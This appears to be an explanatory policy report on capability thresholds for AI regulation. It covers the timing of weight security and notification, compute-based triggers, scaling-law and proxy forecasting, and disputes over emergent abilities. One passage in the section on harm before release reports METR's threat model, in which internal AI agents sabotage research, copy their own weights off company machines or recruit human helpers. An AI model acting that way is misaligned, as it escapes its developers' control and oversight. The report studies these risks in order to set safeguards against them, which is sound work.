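# Legal Duties That Must Apply Before an AI Model's Capabilities Can Be Measured

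## Why duties based on measured capability come too late

A general-purpose AI model learns from a very large body of data and can then do many different tasks, such as writing code, answering questions about biology or operating other software. Some of these abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help an attacker break in. Lawmakers and AI companies have therefore begun to base duties on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability, such as a given amount of help with a cyberattack. A developer whose model passes a threshold must adopt stronger safeguards.

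A developer can measure an ability only in a model that exists, but some safeguards have to work before then, particularly weight security, notification and pre-deployment testing. Weight security means protecting a model's weights, also called parameters, against theft or unauthorised release. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Notification means telling a regulator that a powerful model exists or is on its way. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.

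### From reserved chips to release

Work on a large model begins months before training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reconstructs a typical timeline from the little that companies publish. Three to twelve months before training, the developer plans the infrastructure, deciding how many chips to buy or reserve and estimating how large a model they could train. One to three months before, engineers choose the model's architecture and the amount of data. In the last two to six weeks, they do proxy runs, small training runs that help predict the result of the large one. With two weeks or less to go, they fix the configuration and commit the chips.

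The next step is pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. From time to time the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. In post-training, the developer shapes the pre-trained model with worked examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks. A full run typically takes two to six months. The developer's own staff may then use the model for a while before its release.

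Ability builds up in the weights during pre-training, and post-training adds to it or makes it easier to draw out. A model's true ability can therefore pass a capability threshold (the crossing) at any point in either stage, without any signal that it has happened. A test on a checkpoint is the earliest possible measurement, but a thorough test tends to come later. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that testers should first apply fine-tuning and other enhancements, because a raw pre-trained model does not show all it can do.

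### Harm before release

The risks of most products fall on the people who use them, so testing before sale is early enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that powerful AI is different because a company can put the public at risk merely by possessing a model or using it internally.

Theft is the plainest case. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's filters and monitoring. An unfinished model can be worth stealing too, because someone who takes a late checkpoint can finish training it with a small fraction of the original compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Erben and colleagues put the figure closer to 20 per cent for the post-training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but even then the victim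 would have supplied most of the compute.

METR's other two cases concern use inside the company. Employees might use a model for their own harmful ends while nobody outside the company knows it exists. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might pursue goals that nobody intended. They could sabotage research, copy their own weights off the company's machines or try to recruit human helpers. METR adds that agents could do some of this during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms.

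The theft case needs the fewest assumptions. The weights must be valuable and someone must be able to copy them, whereas the last case also depends on how agents behave. Theft is also hard to undo. A company can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping that use, but if it stops training, the weights are still on its disks, where they can still be stolen. METR compares this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before deployment. It grants that secrecy about an unreleased model gives some protection and that pre-deployment tests are probably necessary, but it objects to relying on those tests alone.

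If METR is right, the duties fall due well before a finished model is available to test:

| Stage | What the developer can test | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and reserving chips | Earlier models | Work on weight security under way |
| Proxy runs | Small models | Notification, if the regulator is to know before the main run |
| Pre-training | Checkpoints without post-training | Weight security |
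| Post-training | Checkpoints close to the finished model | Weight security, with tests ready to run |
| Internal use | The finished model | Weight security and completed tests for dangerous abilities |
| Release | The finished model with its safeguards | All three duties |

### The timing problem

Every safeguard has a lead time, the time between deciding to build it and having it work. Call the lead time L and the moment of the crossing T. For the safeguard to be working at the crossing, the developer must start on it no later than

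T − L.

If L is longer than the part of training before the crossing, this date falls before training begins, when there is no model to test. A duty therefore has to apply during training or earlier, but its trigger can be measured only afterwards.

Suppose pre-training starts on 1 January, the model crosses the threshold on 1 April, and the necessary security takes nine months to build. (These figures are invented, and real lead times vary a great deal.) Work on the security must start by 1 July of the previous year, when the developer is still planning its infrastructure on the calendar above.

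Now suppose that a law makes the duty depend on a measured result. The developer tests at some moment M after the crossing, finds the ability and begins to build. The safeguard works at M + L, so the weights lie exposed for

(M − T) + L.

With a test on 1 May, the exposure in the example lasts ten months, including one month before anyone knew and nine months of building. More frequent testing shortens the time before anyone knows, and can bring it close to zero, but doesn't shorten the nine months of building.

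How much this matters depends on the duty. If tests are not ready, a developer can delay the release until they are, though it may lose money and market position. Waiting does not secure the model's weights, which already exist and could be stolen in the meantime. How early a developer must notify a regulator depends partly on how long the regulator needs to prepare. Erben and colleagues give the example of an authority that needs four weeks to set up its evaluation systems and assign experts, so it would have to hear of a model at least four weeks before the model is complete.

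### Training compute as a first filter

The usual solution is to tie the first duties to training compute, which the developer knows before training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has abilities on a par with the most advanced models, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, before training ends if necessary. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump later revoked the order. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to assign obligations, but an imperfect one, because most risks rise continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line.

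Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute as a first filter, which they argue must be easy to apply and available early. Because chips are expensive, developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute in advance. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model's design. The figure is also hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model. Capability tests, by contrast, take great effort, can't be run before the model is trained, and let a company choose the ones that make it look good.

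Heim and Koessler therefore propose using two kinds of threshold in sequence. A compute threshold identifies the models that deserve attention and triggers notification and testing. Capability thresholds, applied to the test results, then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. In the meantime, they allow some precautions to rest on compute alone, such as strong security during a very large training run, provided that the developer may relax them if the model turns out to be harmless. A duty can therefore begin on a rough signal, before capabilities can be measured, and end when a better signal shows it is unnecessary.

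However, Heim and Koessler also hold that cruder measures should trigger requirements that are cheaper and easier to reverse, and the strongest security for model weights is expensive and slow to build. Developers who are later allowed to dismantle it still can't recover the months and money they spent building it.

A developer has to decide on its security before its model exists, when no one can yet evaluate the model's risks. This is one reason for the law to use a compute threshold. Gavin Newsom, the California governor who vetoed a bill built on such a threshold, questioned whether regulators should count computations or evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, which would crush small companies. It also noted that several alternative measures, such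 as the number of users, become available only after deployment.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method works from the design of the model. For each token, the network makes a forward pass to produce its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights, and takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

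training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

more than three times the European threshold. The developer chooses both numbers before the run starts. The formula leaves out some details, such as the extra work that very long texts cause, but the error is small in ordinary cases. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of almost exactly this size, Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. Some designs use only part of the network for each token, and there the formula should count only the active parameters.

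The other method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves, typically 20 to 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about 64 days, or 5.5 million seconds, for the run in the first example:

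16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (5.5 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to know beforehand. At 20 per cent, the same chips and days would yield 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 60 per cent, 5.4 × 10^25. All three results are above the European threshold, so the uncertainty would not change the legal outcome here, though it would for a run planned close to 10^25.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 models where both could be used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, allow an error of 30 per cent, and call for an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. There is more disagreement about what to include in the total. The Commission counts pre-training, post-training and the production of private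 synthetic data, but not failed experiments or safety tests. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

### What compute predicts

Compute predicts cost well. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips, excluding staff and experiments, costs about 7 million dollars for a run of 10^25 operations and about 70 million for 10^26. A compute threshold therefore picks out rich developers quite reliably at any given time.

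Compute identifies dangerous models much less reliably. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss (the model's prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. The correlation between compute and loss is the strongest, but the one between loss and capability can be very weak. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues add that compute gives some guidance to a model's average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any one task. This matters because a capability threshold usually concerns something narrow, such as skill at cyberattacks.

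Two developments further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Post-training can bring large gains for little extra compute, and a model can also perform better after training when it uses more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold covers the compute used to generate answers. It concludes that training compute remains useful for identifying models at the training stage but cannot be the basis for regulating what happens afterwards.

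A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name only a handful of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising that threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

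A compute trigger works well for notification, since the regulator needs only to learn that a very large run is coming. For testing, it gives the developer reason to prepare, but doesn't show which dangerous ability to expect. Weight security is the hardest duty to settle by compute. Protecting a model against a lone criminal is a very different project from protecting it against a foreign intelligence service, and a developer choosing between them at the planning stage has to judge what the finished model will be able to do.

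## How capability is forecast from scaling laws and small training runs

Developers use a capability forecast to predict what a finished model will be able to do. They first developed the technique for commercial reasons. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know beforehand which design will give the best result for the money. Its engineers train small models, measure how they improve with size and data, and extend the trend to the large one. A scaling law is the equation fitted to this trend.

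The most established scaling laws predict loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. A capability threshold, however, concerns a downstream task, one that people care about, such as writing code. The traditional forecast therefore has two stages. It first predicts loss from the training plan, then predicts the score on the task from that loss.

### From a training plan to a loss

The standard formula comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with this equation:

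L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, since the next word of a text can't always be guessed. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

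To fit the law, a computer program searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained a larger model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

size penalty = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

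data penalty = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14 per cent. The forecast depends only on N and D, which the developer chooses before the run. It also shows diminishing returns, since doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by only about a fifth.

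The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original fit had two faults. DeepMind's program stopped searching too early, as a DeepMind researcher later confirmed, and the paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

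The correction barely changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla, raising it from 1.94 to 1.97. For the model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens in the previous section, it raises the loss from 1.82 to 1.89, about doubling the gap. The old prediction for this model is almost as low as 1.8172, which under the new constants is the limit for a perfect predictor. (Both sets of constants describe DeepMind's own training text, and another developer would have to fit its own.) An error that is barely visible near the small runs can therefore become serious at larger scales. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large model grows.

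Developers use the formula mainly to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. This is easier than forecasting the loss because, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant when the two exponents are about equal. Even so, the faulty fit implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

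### From a loss to a score

A loss of 1.94 doesn't tell anyone whether a model can write a working program. The second stage links the loss to a score on one task. A model with a high loss can only guess, and on questions with four options it gets about 25 per cent right. As the loss falls, the score climbs and then levels off near 100 per cent. Forecasters usually describe this with an S-shaped curve:

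score = c + h / (1 + e^(k(L − M))).

Here c is the score from guessing, h is the total rise in score above c, M is the loss at the midpoint of that rise and k is its steepness. The forecaster fits these four constants to the losses and scores of the small models, then puts the loss predicted in the first stage into the formula.

Any error in that loss causes an error in the score, the size of which depends on where the model sits on the curve. Consider an invented task with c = 25 per cent, h = 75 points, M = 0.8 and k = 8. A model with a true loss of 0.80 scores 62.5 per cent, but a forecaster who predicts a loss of 0.85 will forecast a score of 55 per cent, about 7 points too low. Near the top of the curve, the same error in loss lowers the forecast by less than 1 point, from 98.7 per cent at a loss of 0.30 to 98.0 per cent at 0.35. At the midpoint, a small error in loss changes the score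 by about hk/4 times as much, which in this example is 1.5 points for each 0.01 of loss.

This is awkward for capability thresholds, because the steep part of the curve is where a model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. A forecaster who overestimates the loss underestimates the model's ability, so the developer may start on its safeguards too late.

The curve itself can also be wrong. If every small model is still guessing, their scores don't show when performance will start to improve or how quickly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same average loss but differ in which tokens they predict well. Some tasks also don't follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found predictable improvement on only 39 per cent of 46 tasks.

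### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast for a leading model. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. To do this, it fitted a scaling law, with compute as the only input, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results, and the final loss closely matched the prediction.

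OpenAI then predicted a capability directly from compute, with no loss in between. The task was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted the law

average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k,

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A model that improves from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 would probably fail a single-attempt test both times, but on the logarithmic scale this is as large a step as going from one in 100 to one in 10.

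The small models for this forecast used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that its predictions were almost as accurate for four of the other groups, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

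The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from attempts that all fail. It therefore cannot forecast a dangerous ability that small models lack entirely. Forecasting across a thousandfold gap in compute may also be too ambitious. A later paper, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), used smaller models to predict the pass rate of an open model, Pythia-12B. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models' compute was within about a factor of 100 of Pythia-12B's, and got worse when the gap was larger.

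OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. But its GPT-4 report left out the model's size, compute, data and training method, and the graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so no outsider could have repeated the forecast.

### Ladders of small models

A model ladder is a set of small models with the same architecture and training data as the planned large model. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used one to predict the task performance of two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each for four lengths of time. These 16 runs used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, less than 1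 per cent of the compute for the two large models.

The forecast had two stages, but the first predicted "task loss" instead of general loss. Task loss measures how low a probability a model assigns to the correct answers on a particular test. Across eight multiple-choice tests, the forecast scores were off by about 4 percentage points on average, and on four of the tests they were within 2 points for both models.

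The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show how errors carry over from one stage to the next. The figures below are relative errors, and the middle column shows the error of the S-shaped curve when the researchers used the true loss as its input.

| Test | Error in task loss | Error in score from the true loss | Error in score from both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
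| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, two moderate errors reinforced each other and made the forecast too low. On CommonsenseQA, a large error in the loss had much less effect on the score.

Bhagia and colleagues also measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten checkpoints. Tests with more variation tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can measure this variation before the large run, so it could report which of its forecasts deserve less trust.

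### A direct law from training budget to score

If errors build up between stages, a forecaster might do better with only one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this at Apple, with 130 training experiments, models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks (standard tests) covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their law is

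−log(Q) = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero. The law has the same form as OpenAI's for HumanEval, but here it covers ordinary accuracy on many tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores 61 per cent and α is 0.2. Then −log(0.61) is about 0.5. Ten times the compute divides this by 10^0.2, or 1.58, to give 0.32, which corresponds to a score of about 73 per cent. A hundred times the compute gives a score of about 82 per cent.

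To test the law, the researchers fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics. In a separate comparison on the same experiments, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that grow from one stage to the next.

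Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted scores from model size and data in a single step, their average errors exceeded 30 points. The two results are hard to compare because the teams used different equations and extrapolated over different distances. The larger OLMo model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder, while the factor at Apple was 6.7. The Apple result is good evidence for short extrapolations, but it doesn't settle which method is better for long ones.

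The scaling law also requires small models that score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they report that each task has a minimum amount of compute below which the forecasts become unreliable. The result also depends on the training data, since models trained on C4, a collection of web text, did no better than chance on code and mathematics. They tested one type of architecture and did not calculate how uncertain each forecast is. By the usual formula, their largest model was trained with less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a few hundred times below the European threshold of 10^25.

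Krajewski and colleagues added the number of attempts to their law for programming tests, and predicted the resulting pass rates with an average error of 2.8 points. This extension is useful for judging misuse because an attacker can often let a model try many times and keep the one attempt that works.

### Observational scaling across published models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 published models from 21 families rather than training their own. A family is a set of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a single law that predicts score from compute fits them badly.

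The researchers' solution was to put a measure of general ability in between. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a statistical method called principal component analysis can compress many scores into a few. Three combined scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation between the models, and the first of them, roughly an overall average, for nearly 80 per cent. The law then has two parts:

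ability = θ × log(compute) + ν, with θ and ν different for each family;

score on a new task = an S-shaped function of ability, the same for all families.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second part to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Plotting many more models showed that the apparent jump was a steep but smooth curve, and models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to locate it. They published their equations in May 2024, and four months later found that the equations accurately predicted the scores of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from a curve fitted only to weaker models.

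In all these tests, however, the researchers used the stronger models' ordinary benchmark scores to predict how those existing models would perform on a new task. A planned model has no scores yet, so a forecaster must first estimate its general ability from compute, using the first part of the law and the developer's earlier models. That estimate will be too low if the developer has found a more efficient way to train.

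*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also uses published models, but it estimates an upper boundary, which is roughly how well the best models perform for a given amount of pre-training compute. A high estimate may be more useful than the most likely score for deciding on safeguards, because underestimating a model's capabilities leaves its weights without enough protection.

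### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

Small models and early checkpoints often fail every question on a hard test, so their scores give no trend to extrapolate. But a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict the steps of an expert's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed an expert's solution through the model once and record how well it predicts each token. This takes little compute because the model doesn't generate any text. From these predictions they calculate 80 proxy metrics, such as how often the expert's token was the model's first choice, with extra weight on rare words.

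Patel and colleagues first used the metrics to rank 18 models on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They learned the best combination of metrics from four of the tests and used it to predict the models' order on the other two. The predicted order had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best single metric reached only 0.54, and loss on general web text only 0.36.

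The researchers also used the metrics on very small models to predict how 25 training datasets would rank by the quality of a billion-parameter model trained on each. This method ordered more than 85 per cent of the pairs of datasets correctly. Ranking the datasets by small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

A ranking can show that a new model will probably beat an older one, but a capability threshold requires more than that because a ranking doesn't show by how much. In a third experiment, Patel and colleagues predicted actual scores from early checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-3-7B. They extrapolated over an 18-fold increase in training and missed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The experiment used ordinary multiple-choice tests, and the researchers haven't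 tried the method on agent tasks.

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast from early checkpoints, using scores on 66 tasks from 144 public training runs. It predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the first 20 per cent, with an average error of 2 points. It also gives a range for each score, which was meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time and did so 77.6 per cent of the time. A developer deciding on security can use such a range to judge how likely the model is to pass a threshold.

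### Whether a regulator could repeat the forecast

| Method | What must exist first | What the forecast gives | Could a regulator repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ladder | Small models with the planned design and data | A score for each task | Only with the developer's data and training code |
| Direct law | Small models that do better than guessing | A score for each benchmark | The Apple study, yes, from its published results; a new model, only with the developer's help |
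| Observational scaling | Published models with benchmark scores, and an estimate of the new model's ability | A score on a new task | Yes, with about 10 to 20 models |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions, and a model or checkpoint to run them through | A ranking, or a score if there are enough checkpoints | Only with access to the model's token probabilities |
| Network trained on past runs | The first fifth of the training run | A score with a range | Only with the developer's checkpoint results |

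A regulator could check a forecast from small runs in two ways. The easier way is to refit the equation to the developer's own numbers, which is how Besiroglu and colleagues found the Chinchilla error, working only from a published chart. But refitting can't reveal whether the developer left out runs that pointed to a more dangerous model. To find that out, the regulator would have to train the small models itself.

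The harder part of running a ladder of small training runs is obtaining the developer's training data and methods, which companies rarely disclose. Public data would be a poor substitute, as Apple's models trained on C4 show. Compute is a smaller obstacle. At Heim and Koessler's price for renting chips, the ladder for OLMo 2 would cost about 4,000 dollars, and a ladder with 1 per cent of the compute of a 10^26-operation run would cost about 700,000 dollars.

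Timing limits these forecasts more than cost does. Developers do their proxy runs only weeks before the main run. A forecast made then can support a notification and help evaluators choose which tests to prepare, but it comes too late for security work that takes many months. While a developer is still reserving chips, it has only a compute budget and its earlier models to forecast from. It can use observational scaling or reuse the scaling laws it fitted to its previous generation, but both methods assume that capability will increase with compute much as it did in earlier models.

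## How accurate capability forecasts have been

Researchers usually backtest a forecasting method by setting aside the results of larger or newer models, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Forecasts published before the outcome was known are rarer but more convincing. Both kinds of evidence are strongest for ordinary benchmarks and weakest for the dangerous abilities that capability thresholds concern.

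### Trends on ordinary tasks

Lourie and colleagues re-examined the scores that another team had collected on 46 tasks. For each task, they checked whether the score followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss, because a straight line is easy to extend into a forecast. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) did. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Scores in the last group may still follow an S-shaped curve.

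Seemingly minor choices also changed the trends. To compare models trained on different data, a forecaster has to measure their loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on two public datasets, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same trend on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at a given loss. Switching from web text to code also reversed which dataset looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation.

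Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two studies had in common, and found different trends on three. CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. Since all the data came from these two projects, the 39 per cent may not hold elsewhere, and they say better techniques may overcome the problem. Still, a forecasting method that works for one developer may fail for another.

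Apple's direct law, with an average error of about 2 points, shows that forecasts can be accurate under controlled conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mix fixed, and they describe their claims as conditional on both. The two results are compatible because many tasks may be predictable while a developer keeps its methods constant, but a new generation of models often comes with new methods.

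Forecasts with a low average error can also be far off on single tasks. Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints to forecast scores on ten benchmarks with an average error of 2.4 points, but the errors ranged from 0.1 points on MMLU to 6.9 on OpenBookQA, a science test.

### A predictor that learns from past runs

The three researchers who reported the 39 per cent result also worked on the small neural network described in the previous section. The network learns from past training runs how scores tend to develop, without assuming a particular curve. Hu and colleagues found that its forecasts missed by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which use an S-shaped curve to predict scores from loss. The logistic laws had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave them the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to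 predict.

The logistic laws' error was about four times as large for model families outside the training data as for new runs of familiar models. The neural network was also better at predicting which of two training runs would end with the higher score. It was right 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the logistic laws.

The network needs three inputs:

- the model's scores on the task at each checkpoint so far;
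- the amount of compute between those checkpoints, and from the latest one to the point being forecast;
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to the correct tokens in a sample of 256,000.

About 90 per cent of the improvement over logistic laws came from learning from the history of scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

Because these inputs come from the first fifth of the run, the method can't produce a forecast before training starts. In a run of two to six months, the forecast would arrive after roughly two to five weeks, even later than one based on proxy runs. The researchers also tested the method only on tasks with a simple accuracy score and on models with at most 12 billion parameters.

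### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, which larger models seem to gain suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, under their definition, a model performs no better than chance up to a certain scale and then well above chance. One example is the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives another example at about the same scale, modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. If dangerous abilities appear this way, small training runs may give no warning of them.

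Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the method of scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of a correct answer = p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
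|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted results on continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

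Later research has found sudden changes that the scoring doesn't explain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure. The timing of these rises was partly random. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes addition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. At many model sizes, their scores on longer sums fell into a high group and a low group. The same experiment showed either smooth progress or a sudden jump, depending on which seeds the researchers picked. A developer with only one full-size run may be able to forecast only the odds that the model will land in the high group.

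Some sudden jumps in performance result from the choice of score, but models also learn some abilities abruptly. One hypothesis for why scaling laws are still smooth is that models learn many small skills suddenly but at different times, so the average improves smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, treats overall loss as predictable before training but says this kind of extrapolation fails for individual capabilities because of abrupt transitions.

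A jump in scores that comes from the scoring method can still matter in practice, because an attacker may need every part of an answer to be right. In that case, the danger rises with the figures in the right-hand column of the table.

Researchers have also begun to predict when a sudden ability will appear during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seed. Each model learned to continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in the text. A particular internal component always formed before this ability appeared, giving a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 per cent of the run. Loss gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe then settled the forecasting rule before testing it on two new set-ups, and the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs.

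When Howe designed an artificial language in which the component was useful for another purpose, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Combining the rule with a second signal removed the false alarms. The method works only if researchers already know which component comes before an ability. To forecast a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, they would first have to find such a component.

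### Why dangerous abilities are harder to forecast

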